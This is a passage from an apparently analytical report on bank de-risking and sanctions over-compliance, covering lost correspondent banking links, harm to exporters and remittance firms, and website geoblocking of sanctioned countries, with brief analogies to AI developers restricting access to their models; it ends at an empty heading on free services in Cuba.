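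That last answer is the hardest to attribute to either regulation or profit. If an account earns £5,000 a year and its checks cost £10,000, a bank can truthfully blame either low profits or the rules. Separating the two requires knowing whether the bank would have kept the account if the checks had been cheaper, which none of these surveys clearly shows.

### The case against the simple story

Nance and colleagues accept that banks cut links, but they doubt that anti-money-laundering rules were the main reason. They first traced how the idea spread, using news archives, Google searches, interviews and about 85,000 Twitter posts. Before 2014, writers mostly used "de-risking" to discuss pensions and other investments. Of 2,170 news items that used the word and mentioned laundering, 96 percent appeared after the start of 2014. Within a few years, the US Congress was holding hearings on the subject.

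Nance and Tsingou argue that people in the compliance industry spread the explanation before anyone had good data on it. Banks had reason to like it, since they had long objected to the rules and could now present them as a danger to poor countries. Nance and colleagues think this complaint did more to put reform on the agenda than years of credible criticism that the rules were not stopping money laundering.

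This is good evidence that banks had a motive to exaggerate, but much weaker evidence about why they closed accounts, because a practice can exist for years before people agree on a name for it. Regulators also had a motive to play down the role of anti-money-laundering rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, insisted in 2014 that de-risking was not exclusively a money-laundering issue. If banks were overreacting to its standards, FATF would have had to share the blame.

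Timing gives the sceptics a more direct argument, because correspondent links were already falling in 2011, before the largest penalties. Nance and colleagues cite research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007–08. After the crisis, banks became more cautious and concentrated on their main markets, while regulators made them hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. These changes made correspondent banking less attractive.

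CPMI's yearly figures complicate this argument, because every region lost correspondents faster in 2016 than in 2012. The yearly loss rose from 0.5 to 5.8 percent in Africa and from 1.6 to 3.0 percent in Asia. The financial crisis alone is a poor explanation for a decline that sped up eight years later. The penalties fit the timing better, but so do the new capital rules, which regulators were phasing in over the same years.

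If American penalties were the main cause, banks should have cut dollar links faster than euro links. Between 2011 and 2022, dollar links did fall faster throughout Europe. In the Caribbean, however, euro links fell by 59 percent and dollar links by 51 percent, and euro links also fell faster in most of Africa. This suggests that banks had other reasons too, but it doesn't rule out fear of American penalties, since a European bank that drops a client for that reason may also close the client's euro account.

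Nance and colleagues also point out that most of the big American penalties concerned sanctions. The IMF attributed only 16 percent of banks' misconduct costs to anti-money-laundering violations. Reforms that loosen anti-money-laundering rules won't reassure a bank that fears a sanctions case. The distinction matters less for whether penalties make companies refuse customers, because a bank that drops a foreign bank for fear of a sanctions penalty is still reacting to enforcement. In the World Bank's survey, 90 percent of the large banks mentioned sanctions.

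The rival explanations also have problems. Mergers could reduce links without anyone refusing a customer, since two banks that merge need only one account with each partner. But Rice and von Peter note that most mergers between major banks happened before 2012. Growing concentration among a country's banks accounted for about 5 percent of the differences between countries on its own, and had no detectable effect once they allowed for other factors. They also found no general sign that banks were replacing correspondents with their own foreign branches.

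Capital rules are harder to test as an explanation because they affected banks in many countries at once. Few respondents to the World Bank's survey blamed them, although a bank might describe their effect as low profits. Low profits are the strongest rival explanation. Rice and von Peter found that countries with slower growth and weaker trade lost more correspondent banks, as one would expect if banks were leaving places where they made little money.

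### What happened to countries on a watch list

FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks learn from a listing that dealing with the country has become riskier. Because the date of each listing is known, researchers can check what changed afterwards.

Collin and colleagues combined the dates when FATF put countries on its "greylist" with SWIFT's monthly counts of customers' payments between countries from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country joined the list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 percent. The number it sent showed no consistent change.

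The fall suggests that the warning had an effect. But if the main effect had been to make correspondents close accounts, payments from listed countries should have fallen too, not just payments to them. Banks may instead have refused or discouraged particular payments to listed countries, or customers may have become wary. Collin and colleagues also expected the fall to be largest in payments from countries with strict enforcement, where banks had the most to fear, but if anything, payments fell more from countries whose own controls were weak.

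More recent work on prices suggests the opposite. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money-laundering risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Banks under strict regulators may charge risky customers more but keep serving them.

The watch-list study measures payments rather than links, and it ends in mid-2014, before most of the decline in links. Rice and von Peter compared countries' losses of links between 2012 and 2018. Countries that FATF repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than otherwise similar countries. A short time on the list made little or no difference. Countries that experts and businesses rated as more corrupt also lost more. Years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, partly because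 some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.

### How much of the fall to credit to enforcement

The average country in Rice and von Peter's sample lost 24 percent of its correspondents. These results imply, roughly, that a country FATF named repeatedly would have lost about 44 percent, so a little under half of its loss is associated with the listing. Even this share may overstate the listing's effect, because countries with persistently weak controls have other problems that deter banks.

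No similar estimate is possible for the world as a whole. If the HSBC and BNP Paribas penalties had frightened banks into dropping a tenth of their correspondents in every country, the world total would have fallen by a tenth, but a comparison between countries would show no effect. Such comparisons therefore can't establish whether enforcement caused a large part of the general decline or almost none of it. The acceleration after 2012 makes it hard to believe that enforcement caused almost none, but the losses in countries such as Sweden and the steady importance of growth and trade make it just as hard to believe that it was the only major cause.

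Some of the foreign banks that lost accounts because of enforcement surely deserved to, so those closures were not over-compliance. Governments wanted banks to stop serving foreign banks that let criminals move money. Showing over-compliance would require finding foreign banks that lost their accounts even though a proper check would have cleared them.

The World Bank describes a case in which FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports of money laundering, named a bank in a small financial centre as a primary concern. That bank lost all its correspondent banks. Other banks in the same place then lost many of theirs, even though they had no transactions with the named bank. Large banks also told the World Bank that they feared being the last to leave a risky country, and that some of them left mainly because others were leaving. The World Bank (2015) concluded that some banks appeared to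 be cutting off whole classes of customers by country or type of service. A few episodes and interviews can't establish how common this was, but they show banks refusing customers without judging each one's risk.

The interviews are more useful here than the survey percentages. Banks lose nothing by blaming regulation and may win looser rules, so their answer is weak evidence that regulation was the main cause. It is more credible when a bank admits to following its competitors out of a country, because that reveals poor risk management and the bank has no obvious reason to invent it. The same is true of the 80 percent of large banks that admitted to leaving unprofitable business. Some authorities noticed that banks had recently stopped citing reorganisation and started citing compliance costs. The World Bank could not tell whether the banks' reasons had changed or only their explanations.

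Banks' behavior after the rules became clearer would be better evidence. In the year after the US regulator's 2016 guidance against closing whole categories of account, correspondent links fell faster in six of CPMI's seven regions, all except Africa. Banks leaving for business reasons would have had no reason to stop, but banks that feared enforcement also had little reason to, because the guidance did not relieve them of any anti-money-laundering duties, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

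## What did the loss of banking links cost, and did it stop crime?

When a correspondent bank leaves, the local bank's customers still need to pay and get paid abroad. Exporters in emerging Europe lost foreign sales that they had not recovered four years later. Migrants sending money home from the United States noticed much less disruption, because the firms that transfer it switched to cash. It is harder to tell whether the banks' withdrawal stopped any crime, since criminals could use many of the same workarounds as everyone else.

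### From a lost correspondent to a lost sale

Suppose a furniture maker in Dubrovnik sells tables to a shop in Chicago, which pays through a correspondent bank. The correspondent may also handle a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once it has proof that the goods have shipped. Exporters rely on these letters when they don't know the buyer or couldn't easily sue them. If the furniture maker's bank loses its correspondent and can't find another, the furniture maker has to change banks or give up the order.

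*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) measures what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. It uses surveys in which 23 local banks reported how many correspondent banks they had at different dates, and matches the local banks' branches to exporters in the same village, town or city. A firm counts as affected once any of the 23 banks with a branch in the same place has lost a correspondent, even if the firm is not that bank's customer.

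Affected towns might already have been in decline, so the researchers compared changes rather than levels. If the share of firms that export fell by 10 points in affected towns and by 4 points elsewhere, they would attribute only the extra 6 points to the lost link. They also paired each affected firm with one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity, which left 23,751 firms in 706 places. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the loss. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. (A second statistical method did find small differences, with the affected firms doing slightly better before the loss.)

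In the year of the loss, affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53 percent lower after two years, counting the firms that had stopped exporting. Firms sold more at home in later years, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, and after four years they employed 11.8 percent fewer people than similar firms. Few Turkish firms report their employment, so the employment figure comes mostly from the other three countries.

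These figures are averages across firms, and a five-person workshop counts as much as a car factory, so an affected town did not necessarily lose half its exports.

The direction of the effect is also better established than its size. In a 2024 newspaper column for IPP Media, *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*, Borchert and De Haas gave revised results that linked each firm to its own main bank. Firms whose bank lost a correspondent were 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep exporting at first, and 19.8 points less likely after four years. The initial effect was bigger than the earlier estimate for all exporters in town, as one would expect among a bank's own customers, but the fourth-year effect was little more than half the earlier estimate. The data on main banks mostly cover larger firms, which may cope better, but the discrepancy is a good reason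 not to rely on any single figure.

The surveys count every lost correspondent, whatever the reason, so the results show the total cost of losing links, only part of which is due to enforcement. Some of the lost exports may also have been fake. Criminals disguise payments by issuing inflated invoices for traded goods, so recorded exports also fall when a bank drives those criminals away. But fake exports don't need workers, so the fall in employment suggests that much of the loss was real.

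### Did other firms or other banks fill the gap?

Borchert and colleagues found that unaffected exporters took over only a few of the lost orders, so they did little to reduce the country's loss. Firms in unaffected towns sold slightly more abroad when many of their competitors were affected, but they also became slightly less likely to export at all. The researchers suggest that some foreign buyers moved all their orders to another country when one of several suppliers dropped out.

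Trade figures for 17 countries in emerging Europe also point to a wider loss. The researchers compared trade before and after June 2014, when BNP Paribas received its record fine. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries that lost many correspondents than in countries that lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on firms. The harder-hit countries lost 19 percent of their correspondents on average and the others lost 7 percent, a modest difference to explain such a large effect on imports. The count of lost correspondents also runs to June 2016, so it includes banks that left after the period covered by the trade data. Russia's war on Ukraine also began in 2014, although excluding trade with Russia and Ukraine did not change the results.

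Firms had few unaffected banks nearby to switch to, because about 60 percent of bank branches in the average affected town lost a correspondent. If switching had been easy, the fall in exports should have been small and brief. Small and young firms found it hardest to switch, according to IPP Media, and firms suffered more if their bank had few correspondents to begin with.

The local banks had trouble finding replacements too. Trade finance is concentrated, with the five largest American banks holding 92 percent of US claims. The share of correspondents based in the United States and Germany fell from 73 percent in 2013 to 60 percent in 2019, but banks from other countries only partly replaced the ones that left. In a survey of 91 local banks in 28 economies by Borchert and colleagues, those that kept their access reported that its cost had risen by an average of 35 percent in two years.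 De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz (2022) found in *Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports*, an earlier version of the study, that exports suffered less where the state owned the local banks. They suggest that such banks feel less pressure to pass higher costs on to their customers.

### Closed accounts on the Mexican border

Customers in rich countries lost accounts too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the 33 counties closest to Mexico after residents complained that banks were closing their accounts. Its report, *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), surveyed 406 banks nationwide, including all 115 that operated in the border region. Fewer than half replied. GAO estimated that 80 percent of the border banks, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk.

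That figure counts banks, so a bank that closed one account adds as much to it as a bank that closed thousands. Only some banks said how many accounts they had closed. In 2016, fifteen banks closed 5,396 personal accounts at their border branches, and one very large bank closed 4,402 of them. Sixteen banks closed 901 business accounts. The accounts closed for this reason nationwide were less than half a percent of the total at the very large banks that closed most of the accounts.

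Many of these closures were probably judgements about particular customers rather than over-compliance. Among the border banks that had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, an estimated 93 percent had done so after reporting suspicious activity, and 80 percent because a customer didn't properly answer the bank's questions.

A suspicion report is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. Some bankers told GAO that they filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, from one to four. If a bank with such a rule also filed reports to satisfy examiners, a customer could lose an account over activity that nobody there found suspicious. Takáts's model does not include this effect, because excessive reporting in the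 model wastes investigators' time but leaves the customer's account open.

Banks' decisions about whom to accept are clearer evidence of over-compliance. About three-quarters of border banks limited or refused accounts for money-transfer and similar businesses, and about as many did so for foreign businesses. When GAO asked why, allowing several answers, 80 percent said that such customers attract closer attention from regulators, and 88 percent said that they were outside the bank's tolerance for risk. One banker said that his bank could have had a large business in a border town but stayed out because the penalties for a compliance failure there might close the whole bank.

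Banks elsewhere in the country were at least as likely as border banks to limit or refuse accounts for foreign businesses, but the border towns were unusually dependent on such customers. In Nogales, Arizona, trade in Mexican fruit and vegetables provides almost a quarter of jobs and wages. The owner of one produce company there told GAO that her bank had closed her account because of the money coming in from her Mexican affiliate, and that it had taken her almost seven months to open another. GAO heard such stories in five discussion groups in three towns, which is too few to show how common they were.

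Some towns also lost bank branches. Calexico, in California, lost five of its six between 2013 and 2016. GAO compared US counties and found that one with 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than one with none. The number of reports depends on both how much crime there is and how much checking banks do, so this result can't show which of the two was linked to the closures. Six of the ten bankers who discussed branch closures said anti-money-laundering rules had played no part.

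GAO also applied another researcher's estimates to McAllen, Texas, and calculated that losing four branches could have reduced employment growth there by over 400 jobs. Even if this calculation is right, the banks might have closed some of those branches anyway.

### Sending money home without a bank

Banks regard money-transfer firms as risky and not very profitable. These firms take cash from migrants and pay it out to relatives abroad, usually a few hundred dollars at a time, and they need bank accounts to move the money. GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018) draws on interviews with 12 of the 18 firms that handled most of the transfers from the United States to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years. Two of the four Somali firms had lost all their company accounts.

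Nine of the 12 firms used couriers or armoured trucks to carry cash, either within the United States or across borders. Some did this because they had no bank account, and others because their banks had become more expensive than a truck. Carrying cash was also expensive. One Haitian firm's monthly cost of moving money from its agents to its main bank account rose from about $15,000 to about $90,000 when it used couriers and trucks.

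Most of the firms said they had raised their fees slightly or not at all. Some had accepted lower profits or saved money elsewhere. Treasury officials told GAO they saw no evidence that transfers had fallen. In six small-group interviews, senders reported no major difficulties, although some Somalis disliked having to carry cash to the transfer firm, which could not take cheques or online payments.

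This is reassuring about most migrants but less so about Somalis. Treasury relied on World Bank estimates of the money flowing to each country, which don't cover Somalia, where the firms had lost the most accounts. GAO also interviewed only firms that were still in business, so its sample excluded any that had closed after losing their last account. Over half of the firms interviewed said losing accounts limited their growth, and some of the larger ones had stopped working with agents who no longer had an account.

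### Did the refusals reach criminals?

Some account closures surely did stop crime. Law enforcement officials told GAO about funnel accounts, which receive cash deposits in one part of the country and pay the money out soon after in another. Once investigators had identified this pattern as a laundering method, banks closed accounts that matched it. This worked because somebody had told the banks what to look for, and they did not have to refuse a whole class of customer.

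Closing an account doesn't show that the laundering stopped, since the owner may open another at a bank that hasn't noticed the pattern. Finding out would require following customers after they lost their accounts, which neither GAO nor Borchert and colleagues set out to do. Fines are not much help as a measure either. Borchert and colleagues observe that large fines appear to have prevented further sanctions violations since the BNP Paribas case, while fines for money-laundering failures have continued to rise. But fines can fall because banks behave better or because regulators look less closely.

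The best evidence on where the money went concerns cash, but the US Treasury cannot tell how much of the money that migrants send has moved out of the banking system. Its data from banks leave out transfers made for money-transfer firms, and its reports on cash leaving the country don't identify which cash is migrants' money. Because the Treasury cannot count the lawful money that has moved to cash, it probably doesn't know how much illicit money has moved with it. GAO warned that transfers outside the banks are less transparent and more open to laundering and terrorist financing, and recommended that the Treasury assess the risk.

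Banks had reason to worry about the Somali firms, because Treasury officials said that some had moved money in the past to assist al-Shabaab, a terrorist group. But after losing their accounts, all four Somali firms in GAO's sample were still sending money to Somalia without using a bank. Any al-Shabaab supporters among their customers would still have faced the firms' own checks, which the law requires with or without a bank account, but not the bank's. The closures may therefore have removed a layer of monitoring without stopping anyone from sending small sums. They probably hindered large transfers more, since cash is bulky and easy to steal, and some senders told GAO that they could not send large amounts.

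Illicit money could also move to less careful banks. After a direct link disappears, payments may pass through more banks, and the last one then knows less about who sent the money. One bank told GAO that its risk grows with its distance from the original customer because it has less confidence in other banks' checks. A longer chain may therefore make laundering easier to hide, but it also gives more banks a chance to notice it. The figures on lost links can't show which effect is larger. Thompson's *The new iron curtain* reports experts' warnings that the retreat from Eastern Europe and Central Asia could encourage a shadow banking system, but these are forecasts rather than measurements.

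The evidence does not establish whether the refusals reduced crime overall. It does show that payments can continue after a bank refuses a customer, even one the bank had good reason to fear.

### Which losses lasted

Transfer firms and exporters both lost access to banks, but they needed banks for different things. A transfer firm needs to move money from one place to another, which it can do by trucking cash at a higher price. An exporter needs a bank that a foreign buyer's bank will deal with, and sometimes one whose promise to pay it can trust. Neither cash nor domestic customers can fully replace that. The border traders were between these two cases. Their substitute was another bank, and those who found one mainly faced delays and higher fees.

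A delay in finding a new correspondent bank can still do permanent damage. Some affected firms closed down entirely, according to *Broken Relationships*, the version of the exporter study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues that is forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*. A new correspondent would come too late for those firms, and perhaps also for an exporter whose foreign buyers had found other suppliers.

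The lasting losses occurred where a few large suppliers withdrew from the same places over the same few years. Customers would have lost much less if only one supplier had withdrawn and its rivals had stayed. The same is probably true of AI access controls. A firm that loses access to one developer's model is like the Nogales trader if a rival will accept it and sells something nearly as good. It is more like the Croatian exporter if every developer with a suitable model turns it away for the same reason. An open-weight model would be like cash, since no developer would see what the firm did with it.

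## Do companies cut off more people than sanctions require?

The clearest evidence that companies refuse lawful users comes from websites that block all of Cuba, even from free services that US rules appear to allow. Studies of exports and bank lending have found large losses beyond the sanctions' direct targets, but they don't show how much of the loss came from companies' caution. Most studies can show only that trade, lending or access fell in a sanctioned country, because companies rarely publish their refusals. If they did, researchers could compare the customers turned away with the people and firms that most recent US sanctions name, which should make over-compliance easier to measure than it is under money-laundering rules.

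### Separating caution from everything else

Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in a country when sanctions begin and 60 a year later. Ten of the 40 it lost were on the sanctions list, so it had to drop them. Ten more stopped borrowing because the economy was shrinking. The bank dropped another ten because they no longer looked able to repay, as it would have done in any recession. It dropped the last ten only because its lawyers wanted to avoid a dispute with the authorities. Only those last ten are over-compliance, but a researcher who has just the totals can't tell how much of the fall of 40 they account for.

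US sanctions usually forbid certain dealings with certain people by certain companies. In *Sanctions Overcompliance*, the legal scholar Verdier (2023) explains that a company can exceed the requirements on any of these three points. An American bank might end all its business with a Russian bank when the sanctions forbid only correspondent accounts. It might refuse to serve a Russian company because a shareholder is under sanctions, although the company itself isn't. Or a bank in a third country might apply American sanctions that don't bind it.

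The law can also require different things of different companies. When HSBC settled its money-laundering and sanctions case in 2012, it promised US prosecutors it would check customers against American sanctions lists in every country and every currency. An HSBC branch in Asia that refuses someone on the list is keeping that promise. Another bank that made no such promise and has no other duty to follow American law over-complies if it refuses the same person.

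### Why companies don't just follow the list

Verdier gives the example of an American equipment maker that owns part of a joint venture in Russia. The venture is a Russian company, so even after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it could lawfully sell to Russian firms under US sanctions. But its chief executive is American, so she may not take part in those sales. She could leave them to a colleague, but the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions, might not believe that a chief executive had stayed out of her own company's business. The American parent would also have to worry about the venture reselling machines it had bought from the parent. Several American companies with similar problems left Russia altogether, for instance by selling their stake to a foreign competitor.

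Trying to follow sanctions rules exactly can be risky. Some foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned countries and parties from payment instructions before sending them to American banks. They said they had already checked the payments and only wanted to stop the American banks' filters from delaying them needlessly. The US authorities didn't accept this explanation, and many of the banks paid large fines. A company that refuses everyone connected with a sanctioned country never has to explain why it handled such a payment unusually.

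Sometimes a company has no practical way to follow the list. The US Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods, although FedEx said it carried millions of packages a day and didn't know what was in them. A federal appeals court accepted that the department could penalise FedEx without showing that it knew about the goods. Verdier suggests that the only workable response to such a rule may be to stop serving some markets, which would leave thousands of lawful packages undelivered. Clearer wording wouldn't prevent this forced over-inclusion, because FedEx still wouldn't know what was in the packages.

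Other companies leave for reasons that have little to do with the rules. Over 1,200 companies reportedly cut back or ended their business in Russia after the invasion, including Hilton, Prada and Chanel. The sanctions did not require many of these departures, and Verdier thinks reputation was a large part of the motive. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 1,200 as over-compliance. Some companies also leave because they expect the sanctions to widen. A bank that drops an unlisted Russian bank today will not have to break contracts in a hurry if the government lists that bank next month.

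Companies' stated reasons don't settle the question. The banks that dropped foreign banks had an incentive to exaggerate the role of regulation, but European companies can have an incentive to play it down, because an EU law, the Blocking Statute, forbids them to comply with certain US sanctions. A company that leaves Iran because it fears an American penalty can't safely say so, and may cite reputational or money-laundering risk instead. Verdier reports that other writers call this "covert compliance".

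### Does the government mind?

Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”*, argue that the US government did not foresee how cautious companies would become, and that this caution has undermined its foreign policy. Verdier is less sure. He points out that sanctions officials face states that organise evasion, and that evaders can learn from a precise rule exactly what they can get away with. Officials may reasonably accept some lost trade in return for a rule vague enough to cover schemes they haven't thought of yet.

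Enforcement may also depend on companies being nervous about penalties. Olson (2026), in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, argues that OFAC has limited resources and deters more violations per case by pursuing large, visible firms. If so, much of the deterrence comes from a few well-publicised penalties, and companies that read about them have to guess how close their own conduct is to what was penalised.

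Verdier also thinks that over-compliance does less damage to the aims of sanctions than to those of money-laundering rules. Closing an innocent person's bank account does nothing to stop money laundering. But sanctions often work by hurting a country's economy, so a company that refuses an unlisted Russian firm may add to the intended pressure. AI access controls could resemble either sanctions or money-laundering rules, depending on the government's aim. Refusing a harmless foreign researcher does nothing to stop a cyberattack, but it might help a government that wants to slow down a whole country's AI industry.

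### The exports that nobody had banned

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, 37 countries imposed sanctions on it. The first measures were travel bans and asset freezes. That summer, Western governments also restricted five large Russian financial institutions from raising money in European and American markets, and banned exports of military goods, goods with military uses and some specialised mining and oil equipment. Russia responded in August by banning many kinds of food from the countries that had sanctioned it.

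Crozet and Hinz (2017), in *Friendly fire*, estimated how much the conflict reduced trade up to the end of 2015. They applied a standard trade model to monthly figures for the 37 countries, for Russia and for 40 other large exporters to estimate what each would have exported without the conflict. Including countries that imposed no sanctions helps to separate a general fall in Russian purchases, such as a recession would cause, from an extra fall in Russia's purchases from the West.

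The estimated trade loss was $114 billion, and Russia bore 61 percent of it. The sanctioning countries lost about $44 billion in exports, only 9 percent of it in products that Russia had banned. The researchers left out the specialised goods that Western governments prohibited, so the remaining loss of about $40 billion was almost entirely in goods that companies could still legally sell to Russia. An earlier estimate, summarised by VoxEU, put 83 percent of the lost trade outside the Russian ban, including food exports that fell before the ban began.

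Crozet and Hinz then used French customs records to find out why. Sales to Russia fell more for products whose exporters rely heavily on trade finance, such as letters of credit. The records showed little evidence of a change in Russian tastes, such as a boycott, which should have reduced sales most for goods that consumers associate with France. The fall also did not come from a few large or well-known exporters, as one would expect if French companies had mainly been responding to political pressure or bad publicity. French firms were mostly unable to make up their losses by selling in other countries.

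The finance result fits the idea that exporters could no longer count on being paid. A letter of credit from a Russian bank gives an exporter less protection if the bank may lose its funding or be sanctioned before it has to pay. The published version of *Friendly fire* attributes most of the fall to this kind of country risk.

The study shows a large loss of lawful trade, but it doesn't show that over-compliance caused the loss. Three French exporters could each lose a Russian customer for a different reason. The first exporter's bank refuses to handle any payment from Russia, including lawful ones, which is over-compliance. The second exporter's customer uses a Russian bank that can't fund the purchase because sanctions cut it off from Western markets, as the governments intended. The third exporter decides that Russia has become too unstable and asks for cash in advance, which the customer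 can't pay. All three lost sales would be in products that depend on trade finance.

Comparing Russian importers by bank would give better evidence. If the losses fell mainly on importers whose banks were under sanctions, the sanctions would have been working roughly as written. If importers with unsanctioned, financially healthy banks lost just as much trade, someone in the West was probably refusing legal business. The French results cover products and exporters, so they don't allow this comparison.

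### One bank, two responses

Banks lend from their head offices and through foreign branches and subsidiaries, which may face different laws and regulators. Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, used regulators' data to compare how German banks' head offices and their foreign branches and subsidiaries reacted to sanctions. The paper's 2018 version covers eleven episodes between 2002 and 2015 and compares changes in lending to countries where the sanctions named somebody with changes in lending to other countries.

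Efing and colleagues found that banks in Germany cut their lending to sanctioned countries by about 37 percent, while their foreign affiliates often increased lending to the same countries. In the 2018 version of the study, the average foreign affiliate made no change, and only those in countries with low financial standards lent relatively more. In the published version, lending increased from affiliates in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, and from those in countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany but lacked strong institutions and policies against crime.

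The 37 percent fall is in lending to a whole country, but the sanctions targeted particular entities there. If those entities borrowed little, the banks must have cut off many other borrowers or lost them for other reasons. If they included the country's biggest banks, doing only what the sanctions required might explain much of the fall. So the cut at home doesn't prove over-compliance either.

The affiliates' behaviour is more informative. A bank could lend to an unlisted borrower as lawfully from Frankfurt as from a subsidiary in a weakly regulated country. If the subsidiaries were lending to unlisted borrowers that the head office had dropped, the head office had probably been refusing lawful business. If they were lending to listed borrowers in breach of the host country's sanctions, the sanctions were leaking. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities, and both may have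 happened. In either case, the strength of local enforcement seems to have affected lending even where the sanctions were formally the same.

Lending by affiliates in countries that had not adopted the sanctions may have been legal even when the borrower was on Germany's list, although it still weakened the sanctions. The 2018 version found stronger effects when only EU members had imposed the sanctions than when the whole United Nations had, which suggests that some of the lending moved to places where the sanctions didn't apply.

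Percentages don't show how much of the lost credit the affiliates replaced, because a 37 percent cut in a large loan book can easily exceed the gain from doubling a small one.

### Charities that couldn't move their money

Governments usually exempt some humanitarian work from sanctions, so a bank that refuses a payment for food or medicine is often refusing something lawful. The exemption allows the bank to make the payment but doesn't require it to. Verdier mentions reports that banks often refuse such payments, and points out that most of these payments are probably too small to cover even a modest cost of checking them.

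The most widely cited figures come from a survey of American nonprofits that work abroad, published by the Charity & Security Network (2017), which commissioned the research. Two-thirds reported problems with financial services. According to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*, these were some of the problems:

| Problem | Share of nonprofits |
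|---|---|
| Delayed transfers | 37% |
| Higher fees | 33% |
| Bank refused to open an account | 10% |
| Bank closed an account | 6% |

ACAMS Today reports that some delays lasted several months and that 15 percent of the nonprofits had problems constantly or regularly. A delay that long may be as bad as a refusal for a charity responding to a famine.

Still, the two-thirds figure is a poor measure of over-compliance. The Charity & Security Network defines de-risking as ending or restricting relationships "to avoid rather than manage risk". A bank that delays a transfer while it asks who will receive the money is managing the risk, perhaps badly. Only refusing or closing an account clearly fits the definition, and that happened to at most 16 percent of the nonprofits. Banks may have refused or closed some of those accounts because they were unprofitable or raised a specific concern. The survey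 also covered problems caused by rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, so it can't isolate the effect of sanctions.

The survey establishes that lawful organisations bear much of the inconvenience. To find out how much of that inconvenience the rules required, researchers would need a sample of the payments themselves and a lawyer's opinion on each.

Even lawyers might find some payments hard to classify. In *OFAC, Famine, and the Sanctioning of Afghanistan*, Hoye (2024) argues that after American troops left Kabul in August 2021, targeted sanctions immediately became, in practice, sanctions on the whole country. Over-cautious banks could have caused this. But the Taliban, who were already under sanctions, had just taken over the government, so an ordinary payment that included a tax or an official fee might have reached a forbidden recipient. Refusing such a payment could therefore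 have been a fair reading of the rules, even if it would have been excessive before the takeover.

### How to find out who a website refuses

Online services are the closest precedent for AI. Like AI developers, website operators can block a whole country with almost no effort, and they usually know little about visitors beyond their apparent location.

This geoblocking depends on where a visitor appears to be, so researchers in Michigan can't measure it from their own office connection. For *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) paid for access to a network of home computers around the world, whose owners had agreed to relay other people's traffic in return for free use of a virtual private network. Through these computers, the researchers requested about 8,000 of the world's 10,000 most popular websites from 177 countries. To avoid getting the owners into trouble, they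 left out sites known to be censored and sensitive categories such as pornography and weapons.

A page saying that the site is unavailable is usually much shorter than the real page. The researchers therefore picked out pages at least 30 percent shorter than the longest version they had received, grouped similar ones and read a sample from each group. They counted only notices that clearly came from blocking by location, and then requested each of those pages 20 more times. A site counted as blocking a country if at least 80 percent of the requests returned the notice. These rules exclude most temporary faults and checks for automated traffic, but they miss sites that block people without saying so.

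100 sites blocked at least one country. Only three sites blocked the typical country, but more than 65 blocked each of Syria, Iran, Sudan and Cuba, all of which the researchers describe as under US sanctions. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, also gave the researchers data on which countries its customers had chosen to block in July 2018.

| Country | Popular sites blocking it | Cloudflare's enterprise customers | Cloudflare's free customers |
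|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 71 | 13.7% | 0.02% |
| Iran | 67 | 15.6% | 0.09% |
| Sudan | 66 | 13.6% | 0.02% |
| North Korea | not tested | 16.5% | 0.10% |
| China | 11 | 3.1% | 0.20% |
| Russia | 10 | 4.9% | 0.19% |

Enterprise customers blocked Iran five times as often as China, while free customers blocked China about twice as often as Iran. Large sites seem to have worried more about the US Treasury than about hackers, and small sites the reverse. McDonald and colleagues note that North Korea has few internet users and almost no international commerce, so a large company has little reason to block it except sanctions. The pattern fits the prediction that companies with the most to lose will be the most cautious. But the comparison is imperfect, because a software error had let free customers block countries for only a few months, and large companies are more likely to sell things that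 sanctions cover.

About a sixth of the enterprise customers used Cloudflare's tool to block North Korea. If the law had required every American website to block the country, most of these customers would have been breaking the law unless they blocked North Korea another way. More likely, the law required some of them to restrict some services, and they made very different guesses about what that meant.

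A single supplier can decide to block a country for many sites at once. Of the 66 popular sites that the study found blocking Cuba, 44, or two-thirds, ran on App Engine, a Google hosting service. Google blocked access from Cuba to these sites because of its own interpretation of US regulations, and the sites' owners may not have had any opinion on it.

The 2018 study shows blocking and gives good reason to think that sanctions caused much of it. It doesn't show over-compliance, because the researchers didn't check whether each site could lawfully have served the people it refused. Sites also block countries for other reasons. The Conversation's *The web really isn't worldwide* mentions shops that don't ship to a country, news sites that can't meet its privacy laws, and companies that find it easier to block a country than to improve their security. McDonald also says there that estimating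 a visitor's location from a network address is notoriously unreliable. Some users are therefore refused because a site places them in the wrong country, which is wrongful even if the law requires the site to block that country.

### Free services in Cuba

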